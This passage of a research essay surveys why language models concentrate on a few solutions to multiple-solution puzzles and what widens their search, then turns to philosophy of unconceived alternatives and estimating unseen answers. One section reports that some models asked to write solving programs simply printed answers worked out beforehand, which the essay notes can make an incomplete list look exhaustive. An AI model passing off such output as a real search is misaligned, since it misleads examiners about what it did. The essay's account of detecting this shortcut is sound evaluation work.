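HypoSpace found that GPT-4o's answers on causal graphs were mostly valid but far from complete, and MuSoBench found the same for Qwen3-8B on subset sums. The most common failure differed between tests. On HypoSpace's larger problems, the best models gave only valid answers and lost marks only for repeats. In GEAR, 56% of all hypotheses contradicted the examples. Much of this difference probably comes from how hard it is to find one valid answer. It is easy to write down a valid stack of blocks after reading the rules, so the only challenge is to find a new one. Finding even one rule that explains several grids of coloured squares can be hard, and a model that can't do that has no valid answer to repeat.

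Results for longer reasoning were also mixed. It improved recovery in MuSoBench, but in AbductionBench, asking models to write out their reasoning often lowered their scores when they had to generate hypotheses. On one such task, GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 77% to 65%. Longer written reasoning was also associated with lower accuracy within the same dataset, although this may only mean that models write more about harder questions. Listing timetables takes many steps, and each one can add an answer. When the answer key contains a single explanation, further steps can lead a model away from it, and considering more possibilities earns no credit. In AbductionBench, the written reasoning behind wrong answers contained more diverse ideas than the reasoning behind correct ones.

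Pooling 32 runs raised Qwen3-8B's recovery substantially, but when Chen and colleagues tripled the number of proposals on the hardest formulas, recovery did not reliably improve for any of the three models they tried. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different models and problems. Prompting may also matter, since each of the 32 runs started fresh, while HypoSpace's task definitions include the earlier proposals in every new request.

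## Why models repeat a few answers and what widens their search

A model that keeps repeating one valid answer may be unable to produce the others, or it may be able to but favour that one. Recovery scores can't distinguish these cases because they only record what the model returned. Hou and Tang distinguished them by adding clues.

In Hou and Tang's main task, a model assigns five items to five places, given a list of places where each item cannot go. Each puzzle has exactly two, four or six valid arrangements. Hou and Tang asked four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for any valid arrangement, 32 times per puzzle. On puzzles with six solutions, each model's most frequent answer made up 58–72% of its valid answers. If a model chose uniformly, that share would be about 26%. This is higher than one-sixth because some answer always comes up more often than the rest by chance.

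They then added facts that left only one solution, doing this for each solution in turn. The three main models gave the right arrangement 95–100% of the time on average, including for solutions they had freely chosen in only 4–10% of requests. On a second set of puzzles, written in ordinary language, the models succeeded 77–100% of the time.

So on these puzzles, the models mostly repeated themselves because of a preference for certain solutions, rather than an inability to find others. This evidence is limited, because adding a clue also makes a puzzle easier, and finding a solution with the clue doesn't show that the model considered it without the clue. Inability may matter more on harder problems. In HypoSpace's inheritance task, for example, many of the formulas that models proposed were invalid.

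*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes in its definition of mode collapse that training can concentrate probability on a few correct solutions, while a language model generally still gives some probability to every answer it could write. But someone who draws 100 answers will almost certainly miss a solution with a probability of one in a million.

### The order of the search

Hou and Tang propose that the models behave as if they search in a fixed order and report the first complete solution they reach. If Ann, Bob and Cal must each work a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Bob can't work on Wednesday, there are four possible rotas.

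- A search that goes through people by name puts Ann on Monday, Bob on Tuesday and Cal on Wednesday.
- A search that starts with whoever has the fewest options puts Bob on Monday, Ann on Tuesday and Cal on Wednesday.

Both rotas are valid, so the order of the search decides which one it finds. The result also depends on the order in which the puzzle lists the days. If the puzzle lists them backwards, the fewest-options search puts Bob on Tuesday, Ann on Wednesday and Cal on Monday.

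Earlier data suggested that the models followed the fewest-options rule. To test this, Hou and Tang drew 48 new puzzles and presented each in four ways. Before any model saw the puzzles, they recorded which solution each of the two searches would find. The table covers the presentations where the two searches would find different solutions.

| Model | Answers matching fewest options | Answers matching name order |
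|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 11% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 48% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42% | 16% |

When Hou and Tang reversed the order of the places, the share of answers giving the solution predicted for the new order rose by 42–49 percentage points. Telling the models which order to use for both items and places raised the share by 39–72 points. These experiments are better evidence than the matches in the table because they show that the order affects the choice.

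The account leaves much unexplained. Fewer than half of the answers in the table match the favoured rule. Hou and Tang fitted a mixture of eight search procedures and a uniform random choice to the models' answers. The procedures received 72% of the weight for Olmo but only 52–53% for the other two models, and random choice received the rest. In these puzzles, the item with the fewest options also appears most often in the facts, so the models may start with it because of how often it appears. On the ordinary-language puzzles, the favourite solutions remained 11–13 points more common than the account predicted, even after Hou and Tang had shuffled the order of everything they could.

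Models that share search habits should also share favourite answers. In the main task, any two of the three main models had the same favourite on 63–81% of the puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of them had chosen at random. A second model's answer is therefore less independent than it seems.

### Simple answers and early stopping

Models may also repeat themselves because they are biased toward simple answers. Chen and colleagues found that, on HypoSpace's hardest inheritance problems, all seven models recovered 0% of the admissible formulas with four or five operators, while GPT-5 recovered 68% of those with three or fewer.

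The averages imply that the longer formulas made up about 30% of the admissible set. GPT-5 missed 52% of the whole set, so roughly 30 of those percentage points came from longer formulas and the other 22 from simple ones.

The missing formulas matter less if the aim is to cover every possible set of predictions. Formulas with two or fewer AND, OR and NOT operators can express 14 of the 16 functions of two parents. The other two, "exactly one parent has the trait" and its opposite, need four operators. Most of the longer formulas therefore make the same predictions as a shorter one.

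Causal graphs avoid this problem because adding an arrow always produces a different hypothesis. The preference for simplicity was clear in some models and almost absent in others. On graphs with six variables, Claude Opus 4 recovered 71% of the graphs with up to three arrows and 36% of those with more, while DeepSeek-R1 recovered 96% and 66%, respectively. GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered at least 99% in both groups.

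When a model decides how many answers to give, it can also stop too soon. Chen and colleagues' follow-up had 40 admissible formulas and asked three models to explain their reasoning. GPT-4o found nine and called its list exhaustive. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok-4 found 22, and both stopped because they considered their lists sufficient. The Oklahoma participants also overestimated how complete their lists were.

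Chen and colleagues classified the models' reasons for stopping by searching for phrases such as "all possible" and "sufficient". These phrases show how the models justified stopping, which may not be why they stopped. Early stopping can't explain the low scores in the standard test, where the examiner sets the number of proposals.

### Comparing models with people

If people also concentrated on the same few solutions, the repetition might come from the puzzles rather than the models. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) collected answers from 521 people and three AI models to 270 puzzles, each with three to eight solutions. For the main comparison, they used 100 of the puzzles and gave each one to each model 100 times.

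They measured variety with *normalised entropy*. If a puzzle has M solutions and a share *p*ᵢ of the correct answers gives solution *i*, then

normalised entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*<sub>M</sub> log *p*<sub>M</sub>) / log M

The result is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. With four solutions and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.68.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
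|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Shortest path through a maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Place rooks that don't attack each other | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

People's answers varied more than any model's on every type of puzzle. On Sudoku, where the task was to find one legal placement, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost the same answer every time.

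The human figures combine answers from many people, while each model's figures come from asking one system repeatedly, so the comparison doesn't show that a person would find more of the solutions than a model. Suppose four people each know one solution to a puzzle, all different, and always give it. Their combined answers would have an entropy of 1, even though nobody had found more than a quarter of the solutions. To measure how complete one person's answers are, an experimenter would have to ask that person for all the solutions, as the Oklahoma researchers did.

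The study does show that the puzzles themselves don't force everyone towards one solution. When Wang and colleagues reflected a Sudoku or Minesweeper board, the distribution of the models' answers changed a lot, which fits Hou and Tang's finding that presentation matters. People's answers changed much less. Asking the models to answer as a human would, or giving them more reasoning effort, did not consistently make their answers more varied.

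### What training rewards

Developers often improve reasoning models through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. All correct answers earn the same reward, but training can still concentrate on one of them, because a solution that is already common appears in more attempts and so gets reinforced more often.

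If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem, a solution with a 10% chance per attempt appears at least once 81% of the time. A solution with a 1% chance appears 15% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance appears less than 2% of the time. When a solution doesn't appear, training reinforces only other solutions, which makes the missing one even rarer.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested this with ModeBench, a set of problems for which a program can tell both whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. They measured the chance that two correct answers to a problem give different solutions:

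chance of a difference = 1 − (*q*₁² + *q*₂² + …)

where *q*ᵢ is the share of correct answers that give solution *i*. For shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, this is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. The same sum gives an *effective number* of solutions, 1/0.52, or about 1.9. In other words, the answers are about as varied as if the model divided them evenly between two solutions.

Researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of reinforcement learning on five kinds of problem. The variety of its answers fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming test problems in more than one way. After one version of the training, that number fell to 22.

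Reinforcement learning can make a model's favourite solution more dominant, but Hou and Tang's results suggest that a model can have a strong favourite without it. They tested three versions of Olmo 3 7B Think from successive stages of its training. The favourite solution took 64% of valid answers in the version trained only on examples, 70% after training on preferences between answers, and still 70% after reinforcement learning. The difference from ModeBench may arise because d'Aliberti and colleagues trained on the same kinds of problem they tested, whereas Olmo's developers trained it for general use.

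The seven larger models that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions. The researchers had no earlier versions of these models to compare, so they couldn't tell how much training contributed. The wording of the problems also contributed. When the researchers removed hints about how to solve some algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average of almost one more distinct solution per eight correct answers.

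### More draws and more randomness

Asking the same question many times is the simplest remedy, but a model may still find few different solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol each of 480 problems 512 times. On graph-colouring problems, which require colouring points so that no two connected points match, it found an average of 1.7 to 2.6 solutions, depending on the difficulty. On the easiest programming problems, it found an average of 3.75 of about 222 solutions. A sampler that chose evenly among 222 solutions would find about 200 of them in 512 draws.

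More draws helped most on a meal-planning task, where the model found five to seven of about 16 solutions and doubling the draws from 256 to 512 still added more than half a solution per problem. Extra draws are therefore worth taking while they keep producing new answers, but a long run of repeats doesn't mean the list is complete. This is what the bound for concentrated samplers predicts when the draws are independent.

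Another remedy is to make unlikely words more probable by raising a setting called the *temperature*. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two possible next words have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%.

Hou and Tang measured *breadth*, the effective number of solutions divided by the actual number. Raising the temperature by 0.25 increased breadth by only 2–9 points in their main task. Raising it by 0.5 left Olmo and gpt-oss-20b with almost no valid answers. On HypoSpace's hardest formulas, varying the temperature between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect on recovery. One likely reason is that temperature acts on every word, so raising it makes both a different solution and a mistake in the middle of the reasoning more likely.

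### Changing the question

If models follow the order of a puzzle's parts, shuffling those parts should change the answers. For each request, Hou and Tang randomly relabeled the places and shuffled the facts, then translated the answers back to the original labels. Breadth rose by 28–39 points in all four models, while validity changed by less than 3 points. On six-solution puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B's effective number of solutions rose from about 2.5 to 4.6.

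Asking the models to choose a valid solution at random changed breadth by no more than 2 points. The search account can explain this. A model that reports the first solution it finds will find the same one if only the instruction changes, but shuffling the puzzle changes which solution comes first.

Shuffling worked less well on the ordinary-language puzzles, where it added 13–26 points of breadth and lowered Qwen3-1.7B's validity by 4 points. It also requires a problem whose parts can be relabelled or reordered without changing the solutions. This is easy with causal graphs, because variable names are arbitrary, but harder with a medical history, where the order of events is part of the evidence.

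Another approach is to show the model its earlier answers and ask for a different one. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, tried this on school maths problems with one right answer but several ways to reach it. They measured variety as the share of distinct arithmetic steps across about five solutions. For Qwen3-8B, variety rose from 35% with independent requests to 80% when each request included the earlier solutions, and accuracy stayed at 91%. For the larger Qwen3-14B, variety rose from 32% to 59%, but accuracy fell from 94% to 73%. Some of that loss may come from answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

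Troshin and colleagues also asked for all the solutions in one response. For every model, this produced more variety than independent requests did, but the models chose how many solutions to give and averaged only two to four. A shorter list has fewer chances to repeat a step, which probably explains part of the improvement.

Chen and colleagues tried to overcome the models' preference for simple answers by asking them separately for formulas with no operators, one operator, two, and so on. The published percentages correspond to 78 admissible formulas, 49 simple and 29 more complex. The table shows how many of each the models found.

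| Model | Simple, ordinary requests | Complex, ordinary requests | Simple, by complexity | Complex, by complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 26 | 0 | 24 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Four of the seven models found more formulas this way, but the combined total fell from 124 to 115. GPT-5 lost seven simple formulas and gained one complex one. Telling the models to use more operators evidently wasn't enough to get a valid complex formula from most of them, which suggests some inability to write complex formulas as well as a preference for simple ones. The method also used the answer key, because Chen and colleagues divided the requests between levels according to how many admissible formulas each level contained.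 An investigator without the full list would have to guess how to divide them.

Combining different models has a smaller but more reliable effect. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four answers from each of two models and compared them with eight answers from one. For all 21 pairs, the mixture contained 0.1 to 0.3 more distinct solutions than the average of its two members, but only ten mixtures contained more than either member alone. The gains may have been small because different models favour the same answers, as Hou and Tang found.

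### Training for variety

Changing only the prompt doesn't change the model's preferences. To change them, d'Aliberti and colleagues tried *replay*. During training, they stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all the stored examples equally. A solution found once then counted as much as one found a thousand times, which breaks the feedback described earlier.

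On a model with half a billion parameters, the main version of the replay method solved 90% more problems within eight attempts than a standard method did, with 1.9 times the effective number of solutions. So the gain in variety did not reduce accuracy. However, replay can preserve only solutions the model has already found, and it needs a program that can check whether two solutions differ.

Researchers can also design a model from the start to produce several solutions. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026) describe one such model, GRAM, in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*. GRAM refines an internal representation of a problem step by step and adds random noise at each step, so different runs can end at different solutions. The team tested it on puzzles that involve placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

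| Model | Solutions found in 20 samples, 8×8 board | Solutions found in 20 samples, 10×10 board |
|---|---|---|
| Best model without randomness | 26.7% | 6.2% |
| Small standard language-model design | 84.8% | 53.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 57.5% |

Sampling itself accounts for most of the improvement over models without randomness, since the small standard model does nearly as well as GRAM. The puzzles on the larger board had about three solutions on average, so a sampler that picked each solution equally often would usually find nearly all of them in 20 draws. Even a model built for variety apparently concentrated on some solutions or failed to reach others. Baek and colleagues note that GRAM's training must run sequentially, which makes it hard to scale up to a large general-purpose model.

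### Writing a program to list the answers

A model that can run code may not need to vary its answers. It can write a program that generates every hypothesis, tests each one and prints those that fit. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes a model that had to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that have the form *a* + *b*(1 + *a*). The model's first program used a stopping condition for its loop that the model had marked as possibly wrong. It then worked out when the loop could safely stop, corrected the program and got 70 numbers. It checked the count by rewriting the problem in terms of *a* + 1 and *b* + 1, then listed the 30 numbers that don't qualify.

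Searching with a program is better than guessing answers one at a time, because the model can check that the program has skipped nothing. A correct program passes a test like HypoSpace if the examiner wants to know whether a model with ordinary tools can find every explanation. But if the examiner wants to know which explanations the model tends to think of, the program bypasses the test, because the computer does the searching. A good score would then be weak evidence of how the same model would behave on a problem that nobody can write as a program.

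As with the logic solvers described earlier, a program's list of hypotheses is only as good as the description of the hypothesis space behind it. The program's output also doesn't show whether the program did the search. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts in which models had to write a program to solve a scheduling, logic or planning problem. In 85% of the attempts, the model had already done some of the solving in its written reasoning, often reaching a full answer. Most programs then worked out the answer again from scratch, but 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of it from the reasoning, and 47 programs simply printed it. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, none of the programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of those that ran a search.

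These tasks asked for one solution, but the same shortcut could make a model's incomplete list look like the result of an exhaustive search. An examiner can guard against this by withholding the problem's details until the program runs. When Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in each problem with placeholders, solving in the reasoning fell by 97% and accuracy did not drop. An examiner could also run the program on a new problem with a known number of solutions, which a program that only prints a stored list would get wrong.

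## What can be concluded when the full set is unknown

HypoSpace can score recovery only because a program lists every admissible answer beforehand. Nobody can score recovery for theories of heredity or gravity, because nobody has listed all the theories scientists might propose. Even so, some philosophers find signs of missing explanations in the history of science, and statisticians find others in how often a reasoner's answers repeat.

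### Stanford's argument from past failures

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that today's best theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of. He calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists often support a fundamental theory by elimination. They consider the rivals they can think of and accept the one that survives.
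2. Elimination is a reliable guide to the truth only if the list included all the serious rivals.
3. Past scientists repeatedly left serious rivals off the list because they had not thought of them. The evidence of the time supported these missing theories about as well as the accepted ones, and later scientists came to accept them.
4. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of every serious rival.
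5. Today's fundamental theories therefore probably have well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of. Scientists should use such theories to make predictions without believing that they are true.

*Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) describes the argument that a scientist who picks one theory over less promising rivals also fails to conceive of others that will later be accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of mechanics, which moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. The evidence available while each theory was accepted also supported the later ones, which nobody had yet imagined.

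The underdetermination in Stanford's cases is transient, since later evidence can favour one theory over another, but he thinks it keeps recurring. His argument therefore doesn't need empirically equivalent rivals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* points out that the missing rivals are ordinary scientific theories, so nobody can dismiss them as far-fetched possibilities like deceiving demons.

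According to an older argument, the *pessimistic induction*, today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false because many earlier ones did. Scientific realists, who believe that successful theories are at least roughly true, can answer that today's theories predict far more, and more precisely. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) says that this answer doesn't work against his own argument, which is about how well scientists think of alternatives. Scientists can have better theories without being better at that.

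### Darwin's theory of heredity

In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which he called gemmules. They multiply, circulate and collect in the reproductive cells, and in the offspring they develop into the same kinds of parts that shed them. Under this theory, *pangenesis*, children resemble their parents because they grow from their parents' gemmules, and a trait can skip generations because gemmules can lie dormant. The theory could also explain why people inherit changes their parents acquired through use or injury, as Darwin believed they do, because a changed part would shed changed gemmules.

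Stanford (2006) uses pangenesis as one of his cases in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. The theory assumes that the parent's body produces the child's characteristics. Darwin missed the rival explanation that parent and child resemble each other because both grew from the same hereditary material, as modern genetics holds. On this view, a father's red hair doesn't cause his daughter's, just as one sister's red hair doesn't cause another's. The rival explains family resemblance just as well as pangenesis, but Darwin's supporter Alfred Russel Wallace thought a better theory than pangenesis was "hardly possible", according to the Darwin Correspondence Project.

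Darwin's cousin Francis Galton worked out a theory of the second kind in *A Theory of Heredity* (1875). He pointed out that people can pass on ancestral traits they don't have themselves, so a fertilised egg must contain many more hereditary "germs" than the body uses. He proposed that the unused germs stay latent, multiply and pass to the next generation. He kept a modified form of pangenesis, but only for the less important and less certain cases in which a child seems to inherit something a parent acquired.

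In *To Francis Galton*, a letter about a proof of Galton's essay, Darwin called the essay "excessively difficult" to understand. He could not work out where Galton thought all the gemmules in a male animal's sperm came from. Stanford takes this difficulty as a sign that Darwin could not see the rival theory as a serious option even when Galton presented it to him.

A recollection by Romanes weakens Stanford's reading but doesn't overturn it. In *An Examination of Weismannism*, Romanes wrote that Darwin, in long conversations with him in 1874, recognised that hereditary material might pass from one generation to the next unaffected by changes to the body, and wanted to rule this out by experiment. Romanes spent more than five years on the experiments, which failed. He was writing in 1893, after the biologist August Weismann had made the idea famous, so hindsight may have affected his memory.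 Even if he remembered correctly, noticing that a theory could be false is easier than seeing how a rival would explain the same facts.

Novick and Scholl's more serious objection, in *Presume It Not*, is that most biologists never accepted pangenesis. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it brought the facts together better than earlier attempts, but complained that nobody had proved any of its elements. The botanist Federico Delpino objected that the gemmules, their attractions and their power to multiply were all unknowns. Novick and Scholl argue that these critics applied a standard biologists still follow, which is to accept a cause only when there is evidence that it exists and can produce the effect, apart from the fact that it would explain the effect. Geneticists later met this standard by tracing inherited differences to chromosomes and then to nucleic acids.

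This is a good objection to the example, because if biologists treated pangenesis as a guess, it can't show that they accept theories too readily. But Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford that explanatory success alone is weak evidence, so his argument still applies wherever scientists have little other evidence. Their standard also lets scientists use explanatory success to decide which of several known causes was responsible in a particular case, and they could still be wrong if the actual cause is one they don't know about.

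### Whether the record applies to present science

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber objected in 2008 that scientific communities may have become better at finding rival explanations even if individual scientists have not. A large, well-connected community can find explanations that its members would miss working alone.

Stanford replies that scientific communities escape the problem only if they have improved so much that they now find nearly every serious rival. He also argues that some changes have made science more cautious. Darwin was a gentleman-amateur, but since the nineteenth century most scientists have depended on their colleagues' good opinion for a living. Since the Second World War, they have increasingly had to persuade a panel of scientists to fund a project before they can start it. Younger scientists also spend longer working on their seniors' ideas. At the US National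 Institutes of Health, researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive research awards in 1980 but fewer than 17% in 2003.

These figures show who received grants, not which theories went unconceived. Stanford also cites an experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments above equally well-supported studies of unorthodox ones. This suggests a bias against known rivals, which is a different problem from failing to conceive of rivals. He admits that it is hard to weigh such changes against the benefits of a larger and more diverse community. His claim that science has become more vulnerable is therefore uncertain, but his more modest reply still stands, because nobody has shown that the improvement is large enough.

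Another objection is that Stanford's cases are all failures and may not be typical. To estimate how often scientists fail to think of a serious rival, a historian would also need to count the times they thought of every one. Such cases are hard to identify because another rival could still turn up. Some realists would count only mature theories that correctly predicted something new. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this restriction still leaves Newton's theory, the caloric theory of heat and Fresnel's theory of light, all of which scientists later replaced. Stanford accepts that history provides only fallible evidence.

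Realists also point to continuity between theories. Augustin-Jean Fresnel thought light was a vibration in a mechanical ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept much of his account of how light behaves as a wave. If future theories likewise keep the most successful parts of today's, it may be safe to believe those parts.

Stanford has two replies. First, realists use today's theories to decide which parts of an old theory were right, so it is no surprise that those parts agree with today's theories. Second, Fresnel's contemporaries could not tell which parts of his theory would survive, and knowing that some part of a theory is right is of limited use without a way to identify that part in advance. Novick and Scholl offer their standard of independent evidence as a way to identify such parts in biology.

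### The best of a bad lot

Stanford's cases give historical support to van Fraassen's 1989 objection that the best available explanation may be "the best of a bad lot". Van Fraassen argued that believing an explanation means thinking it more likely to be true than not, so anyone who believes the best explanation on a list must already think the truth is probably on the list. Comparing the listed explanations gives no reason to think so.

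The Oklahoma experiments show how much this can matter. The lists written by professional course advisers contained the student's true major only about half the time. Even an adviser who always recognised the right major when it was on the list would therefore have chosen wrongly about half the time. In general,

P(the chosen explanation is true) ≤ P(the list contains the true explanation)

People also tend to overestimate how complete their own lists are, so they may not notice the problem.

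The philosopher Peter Lipton suggested comparing a hypothesis with its denial, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén argues in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* that this doesn't work. Suppose someone comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A break-in would explain all of this, while "there was no break-in" explains none of it, so the break-in is the better explanation. But the hypothesis that a relative staged the scene would also be a better explanation than its denial, and the two hypotheses can't both be right.

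Lipton anticipated this difficulty and proposed an indirect comparison. If a more detailed hypothesis, such as a break-in at noon, beats "there was no break-in", then the plain break-in hypothesis must beat it too. Dellsén replies that the indirect comparison is no easier than the direct one. Both require judging how well "there was no break-in" explains the scene, which is hard because that hypothesis gives almost no detail about what happened.

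Lipton also argued that critics can't consistently accept that scientists are good at ranking theories while doubting that they have found true ones. Scientists rank theories with the help of background theories, which they chose by earlier rankings. If the rankings are reliable, Lipton argued, the background theories must be mostly true. But the discovery of Neptune suggests that a false background theory can be good enough for some comparisons. Newton's mechanics is not strictly true, but it helped astronomers judge correctly that another planet was the best explanation of Uranus's orbit.

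Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that the objection blames a form of reasoning for faults in the explanations it is given. Nobody rejects the rule "if A then B; A; therefore B" because people sometimes apply it to false premises, and inference to the best explanation likewise shouldn't be expected to guarantee a good list. The analogy is imperfect, because that rule leads to a false conclusion only when at least one premise is false. With a bad lot, the conclusion can be false even if the evidence is accurate and the chosen explanation is the best one available. Dellsén concludes that none of these replies removes the objection and that defenders should revise the inference.

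In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) proposes that a person must have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before inferring that the best one is true. Scientists could then use the inference only fairly late in an inquiry. This would rule out many hasty conclusions, but the rivals in Stanford's cases were not easily available, so the proposal depends heavily on whether a person can be justified in ignoring explanations that are hard to find.

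### Leaving room for "none of the above"

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that people who use probabilities should add a *catch-all* hypothesis, which says that every hypothesis on the list is false. If *H*₁ to *H*ₙ are the named hypotheses, C is the catch-all and E is the evidence, then

P(*H*₁|E) = P(*H*₁) P(E|*H*₁) / [P(*H*₁) P(E|*H*₁) + … + P(*H*ₙ) P(E|*H*ₙ) + P(C) P(E|C)]

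The difficult term is P(E|C), the probability of the evidence if none of the named hypotheses is true. It is an average over all the unnamed hypotheses, weighted by how probable each one is, so nobody can calculate it without knowing them. An astronomer in 1880 could not have calculated how probable Mercury's orbit would be if every explanation proposed by then were wrong, because the answer depended partly on general relativity, which nobody had thought of yet.

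Suppose a mechanic thinks that a faulty fuel pump and a blocked filter are equally likely causes of a problem. A faulty pump would produce the observed pressure reading 40% of the time, and a blocked filter 10% of the time. If these are the only two hypotheses, the pump is 80% likely to be faulty. The mechanic replaces a pump only if it is at least 75% likely to be faulty, and so replaces this one.

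Now suppose the mechanic reserves 20% for causes not on the list and gives the two named causes 40% each. The result depends on how often the unlisted causes would produce the reading.

| How often unlisted causes would produce the reading | Pump | Filter | None of the above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 40% | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| 90% | 42% | 11% | 47% |

In every row, the probability that the pump is at fault is below 75%, so the mechanic should investigate further before replacing it. That probability would reach 75% only if unlisted causes produced the reading less than about 7% of the time. In the last row, the most likely answer is something the mechanic hasn't thought of.

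The mechanic can still draw some conclusions without knowing the missing number. The pump's probability can't fall below 40%, even if unlisted causes always produce the reading. The pump is also four times as likely as the filter in every row, because the catch-all cancels out when comparing two named hypotheses. Wesley Salmon recommended that scientists make only such comparisons. This avoids the problem when choosing between two theories, but the mechanic can't decide whether to buy a pump from such a comparison alone.

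Choosing how much probability to reserve for the catch-all is also difficult. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, its starting probability has to come out of this reserve. John Earman pointed out in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that each wave of new theories would then start with less than the one before. If the reserve is 20% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 10% and the fifth about 0.6%. To avoid putting theories at a disadvantage just because someone thought of them later, people may sometimes need to reconsider all their starting probabilities.

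### When a failed search supports a theory

If scientists have looked hard for rivals to a theory and found none, that may be evidence that few exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, worked out when this reasoning is valid. One motivation was string theory, an attempt to unify the fundamental forces. It lacks direct experimental support, but some physicists trust it partly because they have found no good alternative.

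Their proof shows that a failed search raises a theory's probability under these conditions:

- A theory is more likely to be right if it has fewer suitable rivals. ("Right" here means that its predictions agree with observation.)
- A search is more likely to fail if there are fewer rivals to find.
- The failure affects the theory's probability only through what it reveals about the number of rivals.
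- The number of rivals doesn't depend on how hard the problem is for the searchers.
- The number of rivals is uncertain beforehand. Someone who is already sure that there are infinitely many learns nothing from the failure.

The proof doesn't say how much support the theory gains, which depends heavily on the searchers. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no rivals or several. It has a 90% chance of being right if it has none and a 30% chance if it has several, so its overall probability is 60%. If good searchers would miss all the existing rivals only 20% of the time, then after a failed search

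P(no rivals) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 5/6

and the theory's probability rises to 5/6 × 90% + 1/6 × 30% = 80%. If the searchers would miss existing rivals 90% of the time, it rises only to about 62%. If they would always miss them, it stays at 60%.

Often nobody knows how good the searchers are. If they are equally likely to be the good searchers or the poor ones, a failed search raises the theory's probability to about 69%. It also raises the probability that they are the poor ones from 50% to 61%, because poor searchers are more likely to fail.

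In Stanford's cases, scientists missed rival explanations that existed. The more typical those cases are, the weaker a failed search is as evidence that no rivals exist. A failed search is also weak evidence if few people looked, or if funding bodies discouraged people from looking.

The argument also gives realists a reason to search for rivals they don't expect to find, because if a serious search fails, they gain evidence for the theory they already believe. Dellsén's *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?* discusses Stanford's opposing claim that realists have little reason to encourage the search for radically different theories, since they think such theories are unlikely to be true.

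### Estimating the answers still to come

The repeats in a reasoner's answers can also be used to estimate how likely its next answer is to be new. Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch insects and want to know how many more they would catch from species they haven't yet seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a solution in 1953, crediting the main idea to Alan Turing. GEAR can also be used without an answer key, but it measures how much a set of hypotheses varies.

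Suppose an examiner asks a model the same question 50 times, with no memory between requests, and six of the answers appear exactly once. The estimate is

probability of answers not yet seen ≈ 6/50 = 12%

This is because any of the 50 answers could have come last. Six of them match none of the other 49, so the last answer would have been new in 12% of cases. The chance that the next answer will be new should be about the same.

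With only 50 answers, the estimate is rough. If three answers appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range from zero to about 25%.

The 12% is also a probability that could belong to a single unseen answer or be spread over thousands. The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the smallest likely number of unseen answers is the square of the number of answers seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 6² / (2 × 3) = 6, so at least about six answers probably remain unseen.

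The examiner has to collect and sort the answers carefully:

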